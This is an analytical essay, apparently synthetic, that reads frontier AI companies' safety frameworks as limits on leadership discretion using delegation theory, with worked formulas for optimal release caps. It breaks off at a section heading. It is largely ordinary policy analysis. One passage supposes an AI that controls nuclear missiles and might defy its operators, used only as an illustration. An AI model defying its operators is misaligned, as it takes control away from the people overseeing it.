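# Reading frontier AI safety frameworks as limits on leadership's discretion: a delegation-theory assessment

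## What safety frameworks and delegation theory are

A frontier AI safety framework is a policy that a developer of highly capable AI models publishes about its own conduct. It states which protections the developer will put in place when a model has particular dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon, and who may decide to go ahead. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have one. Delegation theory is a branch of economics about how much freedom to give a decision-maker who knows more than you do but wants something slightly different.

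Delegation theory applies to the frameworks because an AI company's leadership knows more than any outsider about what a new model can do and also gains from releasing it. The questions are therefore how much freedom leadership should have over release, and whether the published frameworks allow about that much.

Critics tend to say the frameworks are too loose. The Future of Life Institute, in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, judged that they have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear decision authority. That may well be right, but calling them weak requires a standard for how strict they should be. A framework that left leadership no discretion would also be bad, because leadership couldn't use what it knows about the model. Delegation theory offers a way to judge how tight the limits should be, given how much more leadership knows than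 other people and how far its wishes diverge from theirs.

### The parts of a framework

Most frameworks center on commitments of the form "if a model can do this, we will first do that". Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, if a model can meaningfully help a novice (anyone with a basic technical background in the field) create a known biological or chemical threat, OpenAI must have strong safeguards against misuse in place before deploying the model outside the company. OpenAI measures this help against what the novice could have done with the tools available in 2021.

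The "if" half is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI has a High threshold and, above it, a Critical one. A model reaches Critical if, for example, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, and OpenAI must then apply safeguards during development as well as before release. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and has added a lower tier for risks that are significant but not severe.

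Evaluations test whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model before deployment, and staff decide in advance which scores would indicate that a model has crossed the threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, which can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies or attacks on the model by human experts. The group considers the scores but is not bound by them, because OpenAI also allows for "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. Google DeepMind sets separate alert thresholds to warn staff that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

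The "then" half consists of the safeguards a framework requires once a model crosses a threshold. Some limit what users can get out of a deployed model. The developer trains it to refuse harmful requests, monitors how people use it, or restricts access to trusted customers. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because a thief who has them may be able to remove the safeguards. For a model over the High threshold, OpenAI's staff write down the ways harm could occur, the safeguard against each, how well it works, and what risk remains.

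Some safeguards described in a safety framework are not binding on the company that wrote it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a table with one column of protections the company plans for itself and another of protections the whole industry ought to adopt. Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following the industry column unilaterally, so anyone reading the policy as a set of limits has to check which column a sentence comes from. For weapons assistance to people with basic technical training, the company's own plan is to maintain or improve its existing protections. Under the industry column, a developer should make a strong case that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard continuously but does not guarantee it.

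Frameworks also assign decision rights. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, ordinarily make the final decision. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function".

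The last part is the amendment rules. At Anthropic, the same two officers propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body. Google DeepMind reviews its framework at least once a year. These clauses matter here because a limit is weaker than it looks if leadership can rewrite it once it becomes inconvenient.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve published frameworks. All twelve have some provision for accountability and for updating the policy, but only nine have capability thresholds. Nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development.

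### How the frameworks spread

Anthropic adopted the earliest of these policies on 19 September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the policy defined levels of capability and matched each with a package of mitigations called an AI Safety Level. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before a model reached the next level. A later edition, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), summarises the original as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

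OpenAI (2023) came next, adopting a trial version of its framework on 18 December. The framework graded models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and the model's ability to act autonomously. The company could deploy only models that scored medium or lower after mitigation, and could develop further only those that scored high or lower. OpenAI was unusually frank about who held authority. Leadership made decisions by default and could do so without the Safety Advisory Group taking part, but the board could reverse them.

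Google DeepMind (2024) published the first version of its framework on 17 May 2024. The document was exploratory, and the company aimed to implement it by early 2025. It planned to test models each time effective computing power grew sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. If a model reached the warning level before suitable mitigations were ready, the company would either pause further deployment or development or add other protocols, such as more precise tests, and the second option already gave it some discretion.

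In the same month, sixteen companies at an international AI summit in Seoul promised to publish frameworks of this kind, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's companion list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, named six signatories that had not published one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

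Governments have since built on the practice. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and GovAI traces New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act partly to the same company policies. Anthropic still describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and uses separate documents for legal requirements that go beyond it.

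Companies revise their frameworks often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, including a substantial rewrite in February 2026 and the latest, version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. Google DeepMind is on its fourth version, numbered 3.1 and dated April 2026. OpenAI's version 2 dates from April 2025. Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company is rewriting it, but OpenAI appears not to have published a successor. The rewrite was prompted by a model called Astra, which was nearing the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had met that threshold, the first of its models to reach Critical in any category. The upper thresholds were hypothetical when companies first wrote them, but they now apply to real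 products.

### The delegation problem in words

Suppose the owner of a workshop lets a manager spend up to $10,000 a month on repairs without asking. Unlike the owner, the manager sees the machines every day. He also likes new equipment, so each month he wants to spend $2,000 more than the owner would if she knew what he knows.

In a month when the machines need $3,000 of work, he spends $5,000. The owner loses $2,000 to his preference for more equipment, but his spending still rises and falls with the need. When the machines need $9,000 of work, he would like to spend $11,000 but can spend only $10,000, which is closer to what she would have chosen. When they need $15,000, he can still spend only $10,000, which leaves $5,000 of work undone. Lowering the limit to $6,000 would change nothing in the first case and leave her worse off in the other two. A much higher limit would let him overspend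 by the full $2,000 every time.

She can't simply tell him to spend $2,000 less than he would like, because she sees neither the machines nor his wishes and so could never tell whether he had obeyed. Asking him for a report first would not help much, since he has a reason to exaggerate. A bonus for spending less might work, but delegation theory deals with cases in which the person in her position cannot tie payments to the decision. That leaves restricting his choices. In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) describe the problem as one in which the less informed party commits to a set of permitted decisions and the informed party picks whichever he prefers.

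The economist Bengt Holmström first analysed the problem in 1977 and returned to it in *On The Theory of Delegation* (1984). *Delegation to a potentially uninformed agent* (Semenov 2012) credits him with proving that, under general conditions, a best set of permitted decisions exists. Holmström also showed that when the set is a single unbroken range, the informed party should get more freedom the better informed he is and the closer his preferences are to those of the person setting the limits. Economists have since applied the approach to central banks, tariffs, legislative committees and the regulation of monopolists who know their own business better than the regulator does. The last case is fairly close to the position of an AI developer.

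In delegation theory, the *principal* is the party whose interests the decision should serve and who sets the limits. The *agent*, here the developer's leadership, is the better-informed party who decides within those limits. The *state* is what only the agent knows, which here is how much release would be best given a model's true risks and benefits.

The decision is how much *exposure* to give a model, meaning how widely, and with how few restrictions, it is used or released. A trial with a few trusted testers is low exposure, general public access is higher, and publishing the weights is higher still. A single scale is a simplification, because a company can use a model heavily in-house without releasing it, and the frameworks have separate rules for some internal uses.

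*Bias*, written b, is how much more exposure the agent wants than the principal would want in the same state. It does not imply bad faith. A leadership team that sincerely believes in its product has a positive bias if it wants the product released slightly sooner, or with slightly fewer restrictions, than a fully informed public would.

The *delegation set* is the set of decisions the agent may take without further permission. It is often a *cap*, an upper limit below which the agent chooses freely, like the manager's $10,000. (The limit is a floor in Semenov's own model, where the agent leans toward too little, and becomes a ceiling if the agent leans toward too much.) The set can also have gaps. OpenAI's rule for High biological capability has roughly that shape, since leadership may keep the model in-house or deploy it with strong safeguards, but may not deploy it externally with weak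 ones.

The fit is imperfect in places. Releasing a model lets the company earn revenue by selling access, but that revenue comes from customers and the principal did not design it to reward caution, so it is part of the bias rather than one of the principal's tools. Leadership is also less well informed than the manager with his machines. OpenAI treats any one-time test of a model's capabilities as a lower bound on what people may later get out of it, and Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments often involve subjective analysis. Semenov found that a principal should generally allow fewer choices to an agent who may turn out to have no special knowledge. This supports, at least mildly, tighter limits on AI companies than a model with a perfectly informed agent would recommend.

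Delegation theory assumes commitment, meaning that the limits stay fixed once the principal sets them. This assumption is awkward for AI safety frameworks, which developers wrote for themselves and can amend.

### The steps of the assessment

Reading a framework as a delegation set takes eight steps, each of which relies on the ones before it.

1. Decide who is delegating to whom. Leadership is the agent, but the board, the public and the state all have some claim to be the principal.
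2. Work out the limits that theory recommends, beginning with the best cap for a given bias, for which there is a simple formula.
3. Estimate leadership's lean toward release, since the recommended cap depends on it.
4. Extract from each framework what leadership may do without anyone else's permission.
5. Check who decides that a model has crossed a threshold. A leadership that controls the measurement can control the limit.
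6. Judge the override clauses, which let leadership depart from advice or from a limit, and the competitor clauses, which change a developer's obligations according to what its rivals do.
7. Test whether the limits last once they bind, that is, once they stop leadership from doing something it wants to do.
8. Compare the freedom the frameworks leave with the freedom the theory would grant.

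## Deciding who is delegating to whom

In the workshop example, the owner wrote the limit and the manager worked under it. A principal is meant to set the limits and also be the party whose interests they should serve. AI developers write their own safety frameworks, so no single party fills both roles.

Someone who can set his own limits and expects to keep wanting the same things does not need those limits to restrain him. If the manager chose his own repair budget, he would set it too high ever to stop him. A leadership team that limits itself must therefore either expect to be tempted later or want something besides restraint from the limit, such as public trust.

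To judge a framework, it is most useful to treat the public as the principal, leadership as the agent, and the published text as a proposed delegation set, and then compare that set with the one the public would have chosen. The bias b is then measured relative to what a fully informed public would want. Other choices of principal are defensible, but they change the size of the bias and sometimes its direction.

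Little published work addresses this question. Most papers that apply principal-agent theory to AI treat the AI system as the agent, as *Governing AI Agents* (2025) does for single systems and *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) does for groups of them. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) also works out caps that a human places on an AI. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), the agents are the companies that provide models, and the regulator designs the rules. The closest paper in subject, Weiss's *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2026), analyses the managers of AI companies as imperfect agents of society. Nobody appears to have published a reading of safety frameworks as delegation sets, so the application made here is new and has not yet been tested by critics.

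### The public and the legislature

The public bears the risks of a release and gets many of the benefits, so its interests are the natural standard. People disagree about how much risk to accept, so "the public's preference" here means what a well-informed representative would choose. But the public can't write limits or enforce them. Weiss grants that managers are not society's agents in a strict legal sense and calls them "notional agents". Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of society. One person TIME interviewed said this gives the board "a flexibility, not a mandate", and knew of no way for the public to sue to enforce the mission.

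A legislature can write limits and punish breaches, so it is the closest match to the principal in delegation theory. Where a law obliges a company to follow its own framework, the legislature lets the company, as the agent, draft the delegation set and then holds the company to it. Formal models of regulation often give the state a cruder choice. In *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025), for example, the regulator either trusts developers to regulate themselves or requires verification before deployment, while delegation theory is mostly about the options between those two.

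Those options can backfire. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models one company that builds a general-purpose model and another that fine-tunes it for a particular use. Both invest in safety. In one example, the product reaches a safety level of one half without regulation. Setting a legal minimum somewhat below one half for the fine-tuning company can lead the first company to cut its investment, leaving the product only as safe as the law requires. In other cases, suitable minimums raise safety and benefit both companies by providing a commitment they lacked. A developer may therefore sincerely want a limit that it would not keep to on its own.

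### Boards and trusts

The board is the most practical candidate for principal because it has legal power over the chief executive. Weiss asks whether directors whose job is to protect the public would decide better than a company's founders. He distinguishes two kinds of costs. Conflict costs arise when managers gain from a release that harms society, and competence costs arise when well-meaning people misjudge a product. These correspond roughly to bias and lack of information in delegation theory.

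Independent directors are probably less biased than founders, but they know less about the technology. A director may block a safe product after wrongly suspecting that a founder's advice is self-serving. Weiss expects founders' greater knowledge to matter most where the potential harm is obvious and the hard question is technical, as with an AI that controls nuclear missiles and might defy its operators. It matters least where the technology is simple and its social effects are unclear, as with a music recommender that might narrow people's tastes. Most capability thresholds seem closer to the missile case, which is a reason for a board to leave leadership some discretion.

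Even a board that cares only about society may approve a release that looks reckless. Weiss gives an example in which a product would bring society a net benefit of 5 if the company released it today, or 15 if it first added a safety feature. An investor threatens to cut off funding, which would close the company, unless it releases at once. The board gives in because 5 is better than nothing, and society gets 10 less than it could have. If immediate release would instead do a net harm of 5, and release with the feature would bring a net benefit of 5, the board lets the company close, and society loses the benefit of the safer version. So part of what looks like leadership's bias may come from the company's funders.

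Formal control can give a board little real power, as OpenAI's board found when it removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Almost all the employees threatened to quit, and Microsoft announced that it would hire him. Altman returned five days after his removal, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats.

The investors could also be the principal, and treating them that way can reverse the direction of the bias. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter object that OpenAI and Anthropic raise billions from people seeking profit and then let "self-appointed" guardians decide how much profit to give up. From the investors' perspective, such guardians lean toward too little exposure, so the matching limit would be a floor on exposure. According to Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance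 risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026), Fried and Reiter describe a "kill switch" at Anthropic that reportedly lets a supermajority of investors remove the guardians. They think this protects investors but may weaken the guardians' pursuit of safety.

### The company's earlier self

A company writes its own voluntary framework, so the best candidate for the delegator is the company itself at an earlier date. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies a person who expects to be tempted and to learn something useful before acting.

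The person has a fixed sum to divide between spending now, c, and saving, k. Just before choosing, he learns how badly he needs money now, a number written θ. When he plans ahead, he values the outcome at

θU(c) + W(k),

where U and W measure the satisfaction he gets from spending and from saving. When the moment comes, he values it at

θU(c) + βW(k),

with β between 0 and 1. The lower β is, the less he cares about the future and the stronger the temptation to spend. The earlier self is the principal and the later self is the agent. Only the later self sees θ, so the earlier self can't write a rule that depends on it. The earlier self can only remove some of the choices.

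Removing all of the later self's choices would remove temptation but waste the information in θ. Amador and colleagues found that the best plan always sets the same spending and saving for every need above some level, because later selves with the greatest needs, if free to choose, would spend more than the earlier self would want for any need. Giving them that freedom therefore gains nothing. Under certain conditions on how likely different needs are, the best plan is just a minimum level of saving with complete freedom above it, which is the same as a cap on spending because the total is fixed.

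When only two needs are possible, the best amount of freedom depends on how strong the temptation is. Suppose the need, θ, is either 0.8 or 1.2. If β is two-thirds or less, the later self with the low need wants to spend at least as much as the earlier self would want with the high need (0.8 divided by two-thirds is 1.2). The best plan then permits a single choice. If β is higher, meaning temptation is weaker, the best plan lets spending vary with need. Ambrus and Egorov, in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, corrected part of the analysis by showing that the best plan may include "money burning", or deliberate waste, even with two needs. For a company, this suggests that a penalty for high exposure could be useful even if nobody received the money.

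Amador and colleagues also apply their model to governments. In this case, citizens value public spending but the administration in office values it more, and a spending cap can be the best constitutional rule. Halac and Yared extend the approach to governments whose circumstances persist from one period to the next. Their version is probably closer to AI development, since what leadership learns about one model usually bears on the next.

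An AI company's leadership might reason the same way. It knows that once a model is finished and a rival is about to launch, it will want to release more than it now thinks wise. A cap guards against that and still lets leadership use test results to choose among options below the cap.

Self-binding has two weaknesses as an account of safety frameworks. First, it holds leadership to its own earlier wishes, which may differ from the public's. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the public would want exposure of 0.5 for a given model, leadership wanted 0.6 when it wrote the framework, and leadership wants 0.7 on the day of release. A framework that perfectly carried out leadership's earlier wishes would correct only half of the bias. Second, self-binding assumes that the later self can't restore the choices the earlier self removed, as when someone locks savings in an account he can't touch,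 whereas a company can amend its own framework.

### Limits passed down a chain

In an AI company, authority runs from the board to the chief executive and then to the safety staff, with the public at least notionally above the board. Liang (2013), in *Optimal Delegation via a Strategic Intermediary*, studied limits set through an intermediary. The principal gives the intermediary a set of permitted decisions, the intermediary may remove options but not add any, and the informed agent picks from what is left. All three know one another's biases.

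Take the public as the principal, the board as the intermediary and the chief executive as the agent. Exposure runs from 0 to 1, every state is equally likely, and the chief executive's bias is 0.2. If the public could deal with the chief executive directly, the best cap would be 0.8. A board left to itself would choose a cap of 1 − b + 2m, up to a maximum of 1, where b is the chief executive's bias and m is the board's own. The board's bias counts twice because a biased board wants more exposure itself and also disagrees less with the chief executive. Putting numbers into Liang's formulas gives these results:

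| Board's bias | Cap the board would choose by itself | What the public should permit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 (no effective cap) | Everything up to 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 0.9 | Everything up to 0.8 |
| −0.05 (stricter than the public) | 0.7 | Everything up to about 0.63, and also exactly 0.77 |

In the first two rows, the middle layer does no harm, but only because the public has first ruled out anything above 0.8. The board then passes the whole permitted set on to the chief executive. With a voluntary framework, nobody above the board has set a cap, so the board's own choice stands. Even a board whose bias is halfway between the public's and the chief executive's would then impose no effective limit.

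In the last row, the board is too strict and would remove every option above 0.7. The public does better by removing the options around 0.7, so that the board must choose between allowing 0.77 and holding the chief executive to 0.63. With these numbers, the board is only just willing to allow 0.77.

Those in a middle layer can also want more exposure than the agent does. Liang finds that they would then impose a floor that rules out the most cautious decisions. The investor in Weiss's example has a similar effect by making delay impossible. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, published by the Harvard Law Review, warns that OpenAI and Anthropic moved influence away from shareholders but remain open to pressure from profit-focused "superstakeholders". It describes this as a particular danger for companies that depend on scarce talent and on large technology firms' resources.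 In Liang's analysis, more complicated chains never reduce the principal's loss and may increase it.

Safety staff fit the model badly. They know the test results best, but they only advise, so they have to report what they know to the people who make the final decision. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, described how, at the time, OpenAI's chief executive appointed the members of its Safety Advisory Group after consulting the board, which relied on that group to learn of dangers. He proposed that the board ratify appointments, that members have protection against removal, and that their funding not depend on the company's growth. This problem doesn't arise in Liang's model, where the agent already has the information and the board never receives any.

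### What else a framework might be for

A framework may be worth having even if it never stops a release. It could be meant to signal caution publicly, to make staff build safeguards sooner, or to give regulators a draft. A company can have all these aims at once. Whatever the aims, a text that sets out what leadership may do still describes a delegation set, but different aims lead to different predictions about what happens when a limit starts to hurt the company.

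*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), on how the United States might reassure its adversaries, usefully distinguishes costly signals from "foreclosure guarantees". A signal conveys intentions, while a foreclosure guarantee makes an action difficult or impossible. A framework looks more like a signal if the company spends money to appear careful, for instance on testing and publication, but keeps every option open. It would also be informative if cautious developers accepted burdens that careless ones refused, since a promise that requires no sacrifice reveals little about the developer making it.

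If a framework mainly spurs internal work, safeguards should arrive earlier or work better than they would have otherwise, while releases go ahead. Anthropic (2026) reports something like this. To meet its own standard for models that might help with chemical or biological weapons, the company developed increasingly accurate classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs. It activated the full set of protections in May 2025. This is Anthropic's assessment of its own policy, and it doesn't show what the company would have built without one. Anthropic's new Frontier Safety Roadmap also fits this reading, because it sets "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals that the company will grade itself on.

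If a safety framework is a template for regulation, parts of it should appear in statutes, and it may contain demands that the company doesn't promise to meet alone. Both have happened, and Anthropic's column of recommendations for the whole industry is an example of the second. So far, though, lawmakers have mostly borrowed the requirement to have a framework, not particular safeguards or conditions for pausing.

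None of this would show that a framework constrains leadership. The best evidence would be a case where leadership wanted a release, the framework forbade it, and leadership gave it up despite a significant loss.

Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and led the drafting of Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. He compares the strict reading to Odysseus having his crew tie him up so that he could not steer toward the Sirens. He wrote that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and he held the company responsible for that impression. He says that his own goals were to speed up work on safeguards, try out practices that regulation could adopt, and build agreement about the risks, and that a voluntary pause was not a core goal.

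Karnofsky was an Anthropic employee defending a change he had pushed for, so his account of his earlier aims deserves some caution. METR's original proposal supports it, though. METR suggested letting a developer continue in some scenarios if rivals' scaling posed unacceptable risks and the developer had exhausted other ways to prevent them. Karnofsky also reported "an enormous amount of pressure" inside Anthropic to find that models lacked the capabilities that would have required a pause, though he thought the company's actual judgments had been reasonable. A mere signal or list of goals would hardly have produced that pressure, so at least some people at Anthropic seem to have expected the limits to bind.

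## Working out the limits that theory recommends

A case simple enough to solve exactly helps in working out how strict the limits on leadership should be. Delegation theory has a standard one, which goes back to Holmström, and the numerical example in this and later steps comes from it.

### The best cap in a simple case

An exposure of 0 means that nobody uses the model, and an exposure of 1 is the widest release the public would ever want. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that the public's ideal exposure equals the state, θ, which only leadership knows. The public therefore wants a model with θ = 0.1 to stay almost entirely in-house and one with θ = 0.9 to go to nearly everyone. It thinks every value of θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Leadership's ideal exposure is θ + b, so it agrees that safer models deserve wider release but always wants somewhat more exposure than the public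 does. The public's loss is the square of the distance between actual exposure and θ, so a miss of 0.2 gives a loss of 0.04 and a miss of 0.1 gives a loss of 0.01.

Now suppose the public sets a cap, c. Leadership picks θ + b if the cap allows it and c if not, which is to say the smaller of the two. There are two groups of states to add up:

- When θ is below c − b, leadership gets its wish and overshoots by b, which costs b². These states make up a share c − b of the total, so they contribute (c − b)b².
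- When θ is above c − b, the cap binds and exposure is c. The loss is (c − θ)², and integrating it from c − b to 1 gives ((1 − c)³ + b³)/3.

The public's expected loss is therefore

(c − b)b² + ((1 − c)³ + b³)/3.

Raising the cap slightly changes this loss at the rate b² − (1 − c)², which is zero when 1 − c = b. The best cap is

c = 1 − b,

and substituting it back gives a loss of b² − (4/3)b³. The formula holds for b up to 1/2. Beyond that point, no state is left in which the best cap would let leadership choose freely.

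Suppose b = 0.2, which is only an assumption until there is evidence about leadership's actual lean. The best cap is then 0.8, and it binds whenever θ is above 0.6, which is 40% of states. If θ is 0.3, leadership picks 0.5 and the public loses 0.04. If θ is 0.7, leadership would like 0.9 but is held to 0.8, and the public loses only 0.01. If θ is 1, the cap holds exposure 0.2 too low, and the public again loses 0.04.

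The average loss under the recommended limit is 0.0293. With full discretion it would be 0.04, because leadership would overshoot by 0.2 every time. If the public fixed exposure at 0.5, the best single level, the loss would be 0.0833, more than twice the loss under full discretion. A fixed level beats full discretion only when the bias b exceeds about 0.29.

The cap reduces the loss under full discretion by only about a quarter. Most of the remaining loss (0.024 of 0.0293) comes from states in which the cap doesn't bind and leadership still overshoots. The cap's advantage is even smaller if exposure can't exceed 1, as in the earlier example of the board and the chief executive. Having no rule then amounts to a cap of 1, which reduces the loss without a rule to 0.0347.

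Small errors in the cap matter little. A cap of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.0310 and a cap of 0.7 gives 0.0317. The direction of the error matters more when the error is larger. A cap of 0.6 gives a loss of 0.04, which is no better than full discretion, while a cap of 1 gives 0.0347. Being 0.2 too strict adds twice as much loss as being 0.2 too lenient, at least while the public minds both kinds of mistake equally.

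Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, give a short argument that no rule can do better than a single ceiling in this setting. Under any rule the public writes, leadership will pick the permitted option closest to the exposure it wants. In any state where leadership gets at least as much exposure as it wants, the public loses at least b². The public can reduce that loss only by holding exposure below the level leadership wants, and a single ceiling is the best way to do so.

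The public, or a board acting for it, could also keep the decision and ask leadership for advice. This does worse, because leadership, like the workshop manager, has a reason to exaggerate. By Jain and Roy's formulas, when b is 0.2, leadership can credibly convey only whether θ is above or below 0.1, and the loss is 0.0608. A neutral mediator who heard leadership's report and recommended a decision could reduce the loss to 0.0533, which is still worse than leaving leadership entirely free. A board that approves each release on leadership's word alone may therefore be a poorer safeguard than a cap, though a board with its own evidence is in a better position than the formulas assume.

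### The averaging test

The formula c = 1 − b depends on every state being equally likely. A more general test, which doesn't require this, is that the cap should equal the average of the public's ideal exposure over the states in which the cap binds. In the example, the cap binds for θ between 0.6 and 1, and the average of those values is 0.8.

The reason is that moving the cap a little changes exposure only in the states where it binds, and changes it by the same amount in all of them. The public is in effect choosing one number to serve that whole group of states, and when losses are squared distances, the best single number is the average. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, state the test for general distributions. With a constant bias and squared losses, it is

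t + b = E[θ | θ ≥ t],

where t is the lowest state at which the cap binds, the cap itself is t + b, and the right-hand side is the average of θ over all states from t upward.

Suppose that models fit for wide release are rare, so that the probability density of θ falls linearly from its peak at θ = 0 to zero at θ = 1. With b still 0.2, the test gives a cap of 0.6. If such models are common instead and the density slopes the other way, the cap rises only to about 0.83.

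A reader can apply the same test to a framework without a formula by considering only the models that leadership would release more widely if the limit weren't there. The limit is too loose if an informed public would want these models, on average, to have less exposure than it allows, and too tight if the public would want them to have more.

### What the benchmark implies for a framework

The best cap falls as the bias grows:

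| Bias b | Best cap | States in which it binds | Loss with the cap | Loss with full discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 20% | 0.0087 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 40% | 0.0293 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 60% | 0.0540 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 80% | 0.0747 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% | 0.0833 | 0.25 |

A limit should restrict the agent only in the direction of its bias. Leadership in the running example never wants exposure below 0.2, even when the public would want none. A floor below 0.2 would have no effect, and a higher one would force even more exposure for the most dangerous models.

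Leadership should therefore be free to take precautions, such as delaying a release, running more tests or restricting access, without anyone's permission. If a leadership that leans toward release still chooses exposure of 0.3, it must have seen a state of about 0.1, so the public would want even less exposure. A framework matches the theory on this point if it requires approval for going ahead but not for holding back.

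Limits should also tighten as the bias grows. Ball and Gao show that this holds well beyond the uniform case. If the agent's bias rises in every state, the best cap falls. An exception can arise when only a few states are possible. Anesi and Seidmann (2011), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, found that the principal then permits a few separate decisions, spaced so that in most states the agent is only just willing to take the lower of two neighboring ones. A slightly more biased agent would choose the higher one, so the principal moves all the permitted decisions up. The risks of AI models probably vary too smoothly for this to matter much, but a framework with only two or three tiers is closer to the finite-state case than a sliding scale would be.

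Leadership should have no discretion when its bias, b, is 1/2 or more. The best cap has by then fallen to 0.5, the public's average ideal, and leadership would choose the highest permitted exposure whatever it knew, so its knowledge is no use to the public. Uncertainty about b need not change the kind of limit. Alonso, Gan and Hu (2026), in *Robust Delegation*, find that a single range remains best against the worst case, and *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* gives conditions under which one cap should apply to every agent.

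### When a gap is better than a cap

A delegation set with a gap in the middle, like the one in OpenAI's rule for High biological capability, may be better than a cap, depending on how the two parties' preferences change with the state and how likely each state is.

Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, kept equally likely states and squared losses but let the two parties' ideal decisions change with the state at different rates. They found that with enough disagreement, the best rule makes the decision jump instead of rising smoothly. Amador, Bagwell and Carpizo (2025), in *Generalized Delegation*, restate the exact condition, which is that the principal's ideal must change more than twice as fast as the agent's and the two must cross, so that the agent wants too much in some states and too little in others. The best set of permitted decisions then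 contains just two.

For example, suppose leadership wants exposure of 0.4 for the most dangerous model and 0.6 for the safest, while the public wants 0.2 and 0.8, with both rising evenly in between. The public does best by permitting only 0.35 and 0.65. This makes leadership treat each model as either dangerous or safe, and it cuts the loss from 0.0133 under full discretion to 0.0075. But the example assumes that leadership wants less exposure than the public does for the safest models, which seems unlikely for an AI company.

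Alonso and Matouschek went further, allowing any distribution of states and a bias that varies with the state in any continuous way. Their test uses a quantity they call the backward bias, which *Optimal Defaults, Limited Enforcement and the Regulation of Contracts* (2022) restates. In the terms used here, it is

T(θ) = F(θ) × (leadership's ideal at θ − the public's average ideal over all states up to θ),

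where F(θ) is the probability that the state is θ or lower. If T is strictly convex, meaning that its slope keeps rising, the best delegation set is an unbroken range or a single decision. In the running example, T is θ²/2 + bθ. Its slope is θ + b, which always rises, so no gap can help. In the example with two permitted decisions, T is 0.2θ − 0.1θ², and its slope falls.

When the bias is constant, the test limits how steeply the likelihood of states can fall as θ rises. With b = 0.2, the likelihood can fall by at most about 40% over any tenth of the scale. A smaller bias allows a steeper fall, which fits Alonso and Matouschek's conclusion that a single range is best when the two parties are sufficiently aligned. In *Relational Delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2007) studied a related setting, where one principal deals with a series of short-lived agents, and found that a simple threshold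 is best for almost all distributions when the bias is small.

The steep drops that favor a gap are most likely when models fall into distinct types. Jia (2026), in *Random Cap*, gives an example with a bias of 0.1. In the terms used here, the public wants exposure of 0.4 for one type of model and 0.9 for another, equally common type. If the public permits only those two levels, leadership, which wants 0.5 and 1, picks the one the public wants each time, and the public loses nothing. The best cap, 0.9, leaves an average loss of 0.005 because leadership chooses 0.5 for the first type. The gap keeps its advantage even if states only cluster near 0.4 and 0.9 without matching them exactly.

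The best argument for a gap in the releases that a safety framework permits is probably that a capability threshold may well split models into distinct types, since a model either can or can't guide a novice through making a known pathogen. If most models fall clearly on one side or the other, forbidding a release that suits neither type loses little.

A gap can also encourage the agent to investigate. In Ball and Gao's model, the agent must make an effort to learn the state. When the bias is small enough, the principal does best to set a cap and also forbid a band around the decision the agent would choose if uninformed, which makes staying uninformed less attractive. Semenov also finds gaps at small and medium biases when the agent may simply lack information, but those gaps serve to control what an uninformed agent does. Testing a frontier model thoroughly takes money and time, so the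 incentive to investigate seems relevant to AI companies. Leadership that hasn't examined its model closely can easily settle on a middling release, and forbidding that option would give it a reason to investigate.

### Where AI release departs from the model

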